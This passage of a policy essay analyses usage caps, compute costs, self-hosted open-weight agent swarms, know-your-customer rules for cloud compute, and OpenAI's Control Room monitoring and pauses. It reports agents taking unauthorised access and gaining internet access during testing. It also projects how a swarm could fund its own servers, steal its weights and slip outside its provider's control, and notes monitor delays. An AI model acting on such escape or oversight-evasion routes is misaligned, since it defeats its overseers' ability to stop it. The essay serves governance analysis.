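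Fairness is also a concern, because most buyers seem to want a programming assistant, not a weapon. Zhang and colleagues do not consider using a shadow API misconduct in itself, since official access is expensive and unavailable in some places. They propose that researchers disclose which service they used and verify the model where they can. This would help science but would not limit a swarm of AI agents.

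Enforcement can still have an effect without closing the market. If it raised the resale price from 10 to 50 per cent of list, $1,000 would buy $2,000 of use at list price instead of $10,000. Students would be affected first and a state-sponsored group hardly at all, but for a fraudster whose profit depends on cheap conversations, many of those conversations might become unprofitable.

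## Cheaper inference and models outside the provider's meter

Customers of a discount reseller can buy more inference on a fixed budget. Falling prices let everyone do the same without breaking a rule. A spending cap set carefully in 2025 may therefore allow far more agent activity in 2027, even if nobody changes it.

### How a fixed cap loosens

A budget of B dollars pays for

tasks = B ÷ (p·t),

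where p is the price per token and t is the number of tokens a task takes. With $1,000, a price of $5 per million tokens and 2 million tokens a task, each task costs $10 and 100 tasks fit. If the price falls tenfold and tokens per task rise fivefold, a task costs $5 and 200 fit.

Unlike a spending cap, a token cap doesn't depend on price, so it becomes more restrictive when tasks use more tokens. A request cap becomes more restrictive only if the extra tokens come from more requests rather than longer ones. Suppose a task that took 40 requests of 50,000 tokens now uses five times as many tokens. It might still take 40 requests, each of 250,000 tokens, and use no more of the request cap, or it might take 200 requests of the original size and use five times as much.

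| Fixed cap | Tasks at first | Later, with longer requests | Later, with more requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 million tokens | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 4,000 requests | 100 | 100 | 20 |

Real jobs can be much larger than 2 million tokens. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, describe a test of AI hardware by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. To build the test, the firm recorded over 8,000 of its staff's agent sessions, which used 610 billion tokens and cost more than $3 million. The average session used about 75 million tokens and cost about $370, so $1,000 would cover fewer than three.

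### Prices at constant capability

A fair measure of falling prices has to hold the quality of the work constant. The best-known attempt is a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It used six benchmarks (standard tests) covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and users' preferences between chatbots. For each benchmark, Epoch chose scores that a leading model had once set, found the cheapest model that could match each score at each date, and fitted an exponential trend to the prices. Each price was a weighted average of the input and output prices, with input counting three times as much.

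The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 could beat its score for 12 cents per million.

There are reasons to doubt the highest rates. The figure of 900 appears to come from four models released within seven months of 2024, over which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents. The fall reaches 900-fold only if that pace lasts a whole year. GPT-4's score of 33 per cent on the science questions was also not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Epoch AI itself warns that benchmarks leave out much of what makes a model useful and that developers may have trained on the questions. A small model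 that does well on science questions may still be very poor at staying on track through a long task.

Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, because they generate many more tokens and a low price per token would make them look cheaper than they are. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark, including the reasoning, which is p·t instead of p alone. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they found that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models offering the best value. Across all models, the decline was only a little over half as fast.

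The rate of decline again varied widely around the average. On the science questions, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The estimate for software engineering is uncertain because it relies on only 21 prices from 19 models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

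*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These declines are much slower, probably because the models in each tier improve as prices fall, so buyers get part of the gain as better quality.

| Study | What it holds constant | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmark score, priced per token | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
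| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, priced for the whole test | 5 to 10 times for the best-value models |
| Du | Market tier | 1.9 times (economy), 1.6 times (mid-tier) |

Gundlach and colleagues' figure is the most useful for judging a spending cap, because a cap has to cover every token an agent uses. By their estimate, the $1,000 that first paid for 100 tasks would pay for 500 to 1,000 tasks of the same difficulty a year later.

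This would greatly shorten one of the longer delays calculated earlier. Under a cap of $1,000 a month, the $100,000 attack on HAWK would take more than eight years at constant prices. If its cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, an attacker who waited for prices to drop before starting could finish in about two years. The two-year figure is a projection, because nobody has measured whether the cost of cryptographic research falls as fast as the cost of benchmarks.

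The number of tokens needed for a fixed job can fall along with prices. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites an Epoch AI example in which two models attempted the same university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to get about 27 per cent right. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting got the same score with 5 million. The same token cap would therefore have allowed nearly nine times as many attempts. Under a spending cap, the increase would have been smaller if the newer model cost more per token. At triple the price, for example, the cap would have allowed about three times as many attempts.

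Epoch AI writes in an essay on inference costs that developers can train small models on the reasoning of larger ones, and that engineers keep finding cheaper ways to run a model of any size. Newer models may also take fewer steps to reach the same answer. The fivefold rise in tokens per task in the first example is therefore realistic only if people give their agents bigger tasks.

### Bigger jobs, dearer models and scarce chips

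People give agents bigger jobs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. An operator who always uses the best model at its most expensive settings might get 100 tasks for $1,000 one year and between 5 and 33 for the same money the next.

The same cap can therefore become less restrictive for one kind of misuse and more restrictive for another. Conversational fraud needs roughly the same model ability every year, so it gets cheaper as the price of that ability falls. A search for new software flaws may need the strongest model available, and each new model may cost more to run. But once models can find flaws of a given difficulty, finding similar ones should become cheaper.

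The cost of an agent's task grows faster than its number of turns. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk, puts a task at 20 to 100 turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the software resends the full history, n turns send 1,000·n(n + 1)/2 input tokens. That is 210,000 tokens for 20 turns and just over 5 million for 100, or 24 times as many. With ideal caching at GPT-6 Astra's prices, the input would cost 39 cents for 20 turns and $5.95 for 100.

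Heavy users are increasing their consumption even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of programming agents, valued at API prices, was recently doubling about every month. An operator whose spending grew at that pace would go from $1,000 a month to $200,000 a month in under eight months. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case, since they work for the company that supplies the model, but vLLM (2026), which develops software for running models, reports a shift towards agents among ordinary businesses too. In June 2026, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, produced 64 per cent of the output tokens that the company's enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined.

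The price per token of the best models has not fallen steadily either. By Epoch AI's three-to-one weighting, the original GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in 2023, GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, and GPT-6 Astra costs $20. A token from the newest model therefore costs almost three times as much as one from GPT-4o did two and a half years ago, though the newest model does much better work.

Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a large cluster of chips to buying drugs. But supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, and the raw computing power behind it 2.6-fold. Software and chips better suited to the work presumably account for the difference.

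Chip rents reflect the shortage. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median rent for the newest group of chips at $5.45 per chip-hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024. Part of the rise may be due to more powerful chips being added to the listings. Rising rents limit cheap mass use of agents, but they restrict students as well as fraudsters, and the effect will fade if supply catches up.

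### Agents on a rented server

All the limits described so far depend on a provider running the model. An operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately has no account tier, weekly quota or 429 errors. Ansari rates controls using evidence from commercial providers and treats private use of open-weight models as a gap in what those controls cover. Controls that depend on a platform do not apply to private use, and an operator who retrains the model can also remove safeguards built into it. The operator is then limited only by hardware, electricity and money.

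Quilici and colleagues' tests help show how much hardware a swarm needs. They replayed recorded programming sessions, including the subagents and the pauses while tools ran, on several open-weight models. One was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters. They ran 384 sessions at once on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips (one large server) and 196 on eight of the older B200s. About 44 per cent of the sessions in the test set used subagents, so there could at times be more agents than sessions.

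Memory largely explains the difference between the two servers. A server keeps each agent's cached history in the chips' fast memory. The B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens and the B200 server for 22 million, or about 112,000 tokens per session on each. An operator who halved the length of each history could fit roughly twice as many sessions, until processing speed became the limit.

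At Sarı's median on-demand rent of $9.32 per chip-hour, the B300 server costs about $75 an hour, or 19 cents an hour for each of 384 sessions. A reserved contract at $5.02 per chip-hour lowers this to $40 an hour, or about 10 cents per session.

The sessions may have run slowly at that load. In a separate test of the same model, a change that more than doubled total output also lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Artificial Analysis instead counts how many agents a system can support at a required speed. Its slowest tier for DeepSeek V4 Pro requires 20 tokens a second and a first token within ten seconds for 95 per cent of requests. A person at a keyboard would want responses at least that fast, but a swarm of agents working overnight could use much slower ones.

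Total throughput gives another estimate of how many agents an eight-chip server could support. The agent in the earlier example uses 204,000 input and output tokens a minute. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* lists a peak of 97,619 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, eight chips would handle about 47 million tokens a minute, enough for about 230 agents working at the same pace. The peak is the highest figure across all set-ups tested, including some with several servers working together, so a single server would probably support fewer.

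A larger model needs far more hardware. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on one B200 server. Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, a vendor page that repeats SemiAnalysis' measurements, reports 6,083 tokens a second per B300 chip when each user receives 50 tokens a second.

| Model and chips | Agents or sessions on eight chips | Rent per server-hour | Rent per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
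| DeepSeek V4 Pro, B300, replayed sessions | 384 | $75 | 19 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, B200, replayed sessions | 196 | $64 | 33 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, B300, example agent at peak throughput | About 230 | $75 | 32 cents |
| Kimi K3, B300, example agent | About 14 | $75 | About $5 |

The example agent would cost about $8 a day with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $125 with Kimi K3, compared with $835 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. A budget of $200,000 a month, the highest standard cap at both Anthropic and OpenAI, pays for eight such agents on Claude Fable. The same budget would rent three B300 servers on demand, enough to run almost 700 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis estimates that a company that owns large numbers of chips pays 0.9 cents per million tokens, or about $2.60 a day for the example agent.

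These savings require a busy server. A single agent with a B300 server to itself would cost about $1,800 a day, more than twice the price of using GPT-6 Astra. Self-hosting therefore suits swarms of agents, which a limit on large-scale autonomy would most need to restrain.

Electricity adds little to the cost of running a server. SemiAnalysis' test fleet draws about 2 megawatts for just over 1,000 chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts each. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an eight-chip server would use about $1.60 of electricity an hour, which the rent normally includes. An operator who owned the server would need a 16-kilowatt supply and good cooling, which rules out most homes but few offices.

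Finding a server may be harder than paying for one. Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 10 per cent of B300 listings and 15 per cent of B200 listings in early November. Many sellers don't publish their stock, so the true share may be higher. The company renting out the server can also cut off a customer. What it must check or report depends on the rules that apply to it.

At its peak, the 2025 espionage campaign made three requests a second, about as many as 45 of the example agents. That would use about a fifth of the peak throughput of a server running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic ended the campaign through detection rather than limits. If the group had used its own server, no model provider would have seen the requests, so losing monitoring seems more serious than losing the limits.

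### How far open-weight models trail

A private server helps only if the model on it is good enough for the job. Epoch AI estimated in the spring that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. It put the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and said the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

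The lag is somewhat longer for hacking. In October Epoch AI put the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Test scores may understate the gap if developers tune open-weight models to well-known benchmarks.

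For many jobs, a lag of a few months hardly matters. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. They think this is new, since in their view nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025. Gundlach and colleagues found in November 2025 that open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models usually scored highest. Cheap bulk work, such as conversational fraud, falls in the price range where open-weight models compete best.

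A cap on closed models therefore delays harm longest when the harm requires the best model. If the gap in cyber capabilities between closed and open-weight models stays at six to seven months, an attack that only a closed model could carry out in July 2026 would be possible with an open-weight model by about February 2027. A defender may be able to fix a known weakness in that time. For less demanding attacks, there may be no delay. Epoch AI has found that leading performance reaches consumer hardware within about a year, and an operator then doesn't need to rent a server.

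### Whether an agent could pay for its own computing

So far a person has paid for the server. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own server could keep running after its operator's budget ran out.

An agent needs much less income if it shares the server. At the reserved price, 384 sessions have to earn about 10 cents an hour each to cover the rent, while an agent with the server to itself has to earn $40 an hour. A swarm could therefore cover its rent with work that pays far too little to support a single agent, provided there were enough of it.

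The swarm could also spend a surplus on more servers. Suppose a second server requires a month's rent in advance, about $28,900. If each session earns 30 cents an hour, the swarm clears $75 an hour after rent and can afford the second server in 16 days. At 12 cents, it needs nearly seven months, and at 10 cents it loses a little money. Each new server would also add 384 workers competing for the same jobs, which should lower what each one earns.

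All of this is projection, and the documented cases are much more limited. Some agents can already get more inference through OpenAI's saved resets and automatic reload, but only after a person has turned those features on, and that person can turn them off.

Agents have also taken access that nobody had given them, as did the credential-gathering model in Anthropic's stock-market filing and the agents in the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026. These cases show that agents sometimes ignore the boundaries of a task. They are weaker evidence about acquiring computing power, because access to a system is useful for inference only if the system has suitable chips or a key to a model. The model in the filing presumably kept running on Anthropic's own machines, where Anthropic could still have switched it off.

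To become independent of its provider, an agent built on a closed model would also need a model it could run elsewhere. It could steal its own parameters, which should be difficult at a well-guarded company, or set up a less capable open-weight model to continue the job. An agent that already runs on an open-weight model doesn't face this problem, because anyone can download the files.

A model running outside its provider's systems would still need a way to receive money, an account with a company that rents out chips, and customers who keep paying. Identity checks make the first two hard to get, at least for now. With a stolen cloud account, the model could avoid paying for chips until someone noticed the charges.

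A human accomplice could remove most of these obstacles by signing the lease, opening the bank account and letting the agents look for work. The swarm would then only need to cover its rent.

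## Limits set by cloud companies, AI developers and governments

A cloud company that rents servers to the operator of an AI swarm knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long. An operator who runs an open-weight model on rented chips avoids the model provider's usage tracking but still appears in the cloud company's records. Several proposals would use these records to supervise AI.

### Checks on customers who rent chips

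Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make sure companies renting out computing power verify their customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The government would set a threshold of computing power that covers high-risk development of the most advanced models but not other uses, and adjust it over time. It would also tell companies what records to keep and which customers to report, build the expertise to run and enforce the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

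*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for cloud companies, which would secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. Verification would include confirming a customer's identity, classifying the work (as AI training, for example) and adding up the computing power the customer has used.

Both proposals mainly concern developers of frontier models, who need far more hardware than a swarm of agents does. By the earlier estimate, three B300 servers, with 24 chips in total, could run almost 700 agents. Even if each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for a month without a pause, the total would be about 3 × 10²³ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is over thirty times as many.

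A threshold low enough to cover 24 chips would also cover many universities and small companies. An operator could still stay below it by renting one server from each of three suppliers, unless the suppliers pooled their records. Chip use would also probably look much the same from outside whether a server's agents were translating software or defrauding pensioners.

### What the law covers

Existing compute thresholds apply to training, and none of the three regimes Ansari compares imposes obligations on inference. The EU's AI Act is in force. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training that used more than 10²⁶ operations, until the government revoked the order. Britain's non-statutory code uses comparable benchmarks.

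The American government has restricted remote access to models without setting usage limits. Its export controls of June 2026 applied to two named Claude models, however many requests a customer sent, and led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

Counting inference towards the training thresholds would hardly restrain anyone. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token it processes, so a model with 50 billion active parameters performs about 10¹¹ operations per token. With 90 per cent caching, the agent in the earlier example processes about 24,000 new tokens a minute, or 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a day. A thousand such agents would need almost eight years to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The $100,000 spent on the attack on HAWK would buy at most 10 billion uncached tokens at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Processing that many tokens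 with a model of the same size would take 10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

A useful threshold for inference would therefore have to be far lower and would apply to far more activity. In a large training run, one developer uses thousands of chips for weeks, so a regulator can review the run before it starts. By contrast, GitHub Copilot alone handled 761 million model calls in June 2026. A screening program that wrongly flagged one call in 100,000 would raise about 7,600 false alarms a month on that service. It might also miss a harmful job in which each call looked harmless on its own.

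Inference is also harder to place under one country's law. Ansari notes that a user, a provider, a chip manufacturer and a data centre may be in four different countries. Decentralised networks such as Petals even divide a single request among machines with different owners.

### How well rate limiting scores

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing inference on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Number of mechanisms |
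|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | The idea exists only as an academic concept | 1 |

Rate limiting is among the 15. The top rating means only that the technology is in use. Companies could use rate limiting for billing for decades without learning whether it restrains a dangerous customer.

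A second rater independently scored seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five, and the second rater was one point stricter on the other two. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.74. Unweighted kappa was 0.53. Seven mechanisms are a very small sample, and Ansari draws little from the result. The check also covered only the readiness scores, not the ratings against particular adversaries, which matter more here.

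Those ratings cover 12 kinds of adversary, with four roles at each of three levels of capability. The roles are the developer, deployer and user described earlier, and the fine-tuner, who retrains or modifies the model. The highest level is that of a state. The full row for rate limiting in Ansari's appendix is as follows.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
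| Developer | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Deployer | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| User | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Fine-tuner | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Ansari describes rate limiting as a defense against hostile users, but it is adequate only against those with few resources. This fits the record of the distillation campaigns.

The partial rating against a state that runs its own models is harder to accept. Ansari rates almost every other mechanism inadequate against this adversary, but makes an exception for quotas because they apply at a platform boundary which the deployer "must still cross to reach commercial scale". A state with its own chips and an open-weight model crosses no such boundary. With 100 B300 servers, it could run about 23,000 of the example agents with nobody else counting their requests. It might need another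 company's platform to sell the service to the public, but an intelligence agency could use the agents without selling anything.

A state that used a closed model such as Claude would face someone else's quota, but it would then be acting as a user, which the table covers separately. It might also rent chips from a foreign cloud company, which could limit how many it gets, but that is a different control from a quota on requests. Ansari explains in the same passage that ten other mechanisms fail because the state operates outside the platform's "telemetry, filters, and quotas". Ansari's rule is to choose the stricter rating when in doubt, so "inadequate" seems right. That would make 18 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against such a state, instead of 17.

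Other ratings in the matrix also deserve some caution. It lists per-request metering as inadequate against a low-capability deployer but partial against a medium-capability one, and it's hard to see why a stronger adversary should be easier to restrain.

Rate limits have an advantage that the fine-tuner's row does not show. Someone who retrains a model on a provider's platform may remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the provider still counts the requests. Ansari makes this point about controls outside the model in general. The advantage disappears if the fine-tuner can download the model and run it elsewhere.

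### Developers' own agents

A company that trains a model can run it on its own chips without an account, a tier or a monthly cap. It is both the operator of the agents and the provider of the model, so it sets any limits itself. The monthly doubling among OpenAI's researchers suggests that this use is growing quickly. According to research that Ansari cites, the AI Act applies to systems that a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions. What the Act requires for inference in these systems has not yet been worked out.

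Developers have published little about how they divide computing power among their own agents. They have disclosed more about stopping those agents, and OpenAI has done so largely in response to incidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and that in August the company paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites, as a further reason for caution, preliminary evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

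OpenAI paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This pause covered all training and evaluation of its most capable models. A pause sets the compute budget for the affected work to zero, but it does not necessarily reduce the company's total computing, because other jobs can use the idle chips.

In November OpenAI described a faster and narrower control. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that connects every research job using inference and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

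1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model under training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests inference, the software serving the model checks whether it still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permissions, and OpenAI wants to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the default is to refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. This is safer, but it means an outage stops all those jobs, including the harmless ones. Control Room covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. Customer services have separate arrangements.

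In 35 seconds, a thousand of the example agents could make about 2,300 more calls. That is a small number for most purposes, but the 35 seconds begin at the decision to intervene and don't include any time the monitor needs to notice the problem.

In 凤凰网's account, Control Room reacts to suspicious behaviour rather than to the number of tokens used. It could probably support a token budget, since every research job already has an identifier and must get permission for inference. OpenAI could give each job a token allowance and refuse requests once it was used up. This would catch an agent that had run for a week without doing anything the monitor recognised as wrong. It would also interrupt long experiments that were going well, so researchers would want generous allowances.

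OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, places these controls in a larger scheme covering research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools, which should include nearly all of its agents. The company had concluded from the July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

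OpenAI also argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares this documentation to the safety cases, or structured arguments from evidence, that other safety-critical industries use. It calls full safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star". A safety case could justify a limit on internal agents, for instance by showing that monitors can keep up with 500 agents but not with 5,000.

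The weakness of all these measures is that OpenAI can lift any limit it imposes on itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would give outsiders some control. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

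His speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is a rate limit on model generations, allowing about four a year with a 90-day wait and about six with a 60-day wait. But a wait alone doesn't limit how many agents a company runs. During the wait, the company could put ten times as many copies of the previous model to work on research.

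Embedded evaluators, who have access similar to that of employees, could help enforce an internal budget by comparing a company's stated limits with its actual use. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

### The case for public limits on inference

No rule currently limits how much inference one actor may use or requires the actor to report it. A government could set a hard cap, require a licence above some volume, or only make providers report their heaviest users.

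One argument for laws that cover inference as well as training is that inference can substitute for training. A developer can get more from a model by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, one model needs 10²⁶ training operations to reach a capability, while another needs only 10²⁴ and makes up the difference with more computation during use. A law that covers only training would miss the second model.

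Companies also have weak reasons to limit usage on their own. The subscription quotas and API limits have tended to rise with new capacity, and a provider that tightened its limits for safety would risk losing customers to one that didn't. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf, who is otherwise critical of Amodei, strongly agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). A rule that bound every provider would remove the competitive disadvantage of stricter limits.

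Governments could introduce limits fairly quickly, because providers already meter usage and can change a quota without building anything. Ansari considers rate limiting a primary tool for domestic regulation and for governing cloud marketplaces, but only a supporting one for international agreements and industry self-regulation. Rules on inference would also suit countries with no frontier training to regulate, whose influence is largely limited to how people there use models.

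### Objections to public limits

**Measurement.** Who exceeds a volume limit depends on the unit it uses. If a law required providers to report any customer using more than a billion tokens a day, the Bun rewrite would exceed the threshold only if cached input counted. It averaged about 7.1 billion tokens a day with cached input and 600 million without it. A token limit also counts a token from a small model the same as one from the best model available. Counting computing operations instead would correct for model size, but the limit would allow more work as algorithms improved, much as a spending cap does when prices fall.

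A regulator would also have to trust the figures that providers report. In Ansari's ratings, hardware that certifies which model ran is two to three years from general use, and mathematical proofs that a provider ran the stated computation need more research. Audits would help in the meantime, as they do with company accounts.

Privacy objections depend on what the government collects. Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it's unclear whether existing privacy law permits it. A volume limit is less intrusive because it requires only each user's name and total use. But stopping people from spreading their use over several companies would require a central register of how much AI each person uses. Even without prompts, the register would reveal something about people's work and habits. Reporting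 only the largest users would avoid most of this problem, but it would miss an operator with thousands of small accounts.

Competition is a concern partly because of who is proposing the rules. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. A volume rule could also favour established companies more directly. If it capped what customers could buy but not developers' internal agents, a developer could run a swarm that none of its customers could legally match. A start-up competing with that developer would suffer most. Any cap on customers should therefore also apply to the developer's own agents, which outsiders know least about.

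The hardest objection to answer is that a strict cap on commercial models would push heavy users towards resellers, foreign suppliers and private servers, where running a swarm can already be far cheaper. Ansari cites arguments that open-weight models have made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete, and that restricting access to these models without also governing hardware moves the risk elsewhere. A cap would still delay operators who need the best closed models, but others would switch. The provider could then no longer detect what they were doing, and that loss could outweigh the benefit of the cap.

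Requiring reports of heavy use would drive away fewer customers than capping it, since honest companies could carry on as before. Reporting would still miss private servers unless cloud companies also had to report who rents their chips, with a threshold far below the one for frontier training. Neither requirement would cover operators who own their hardware.
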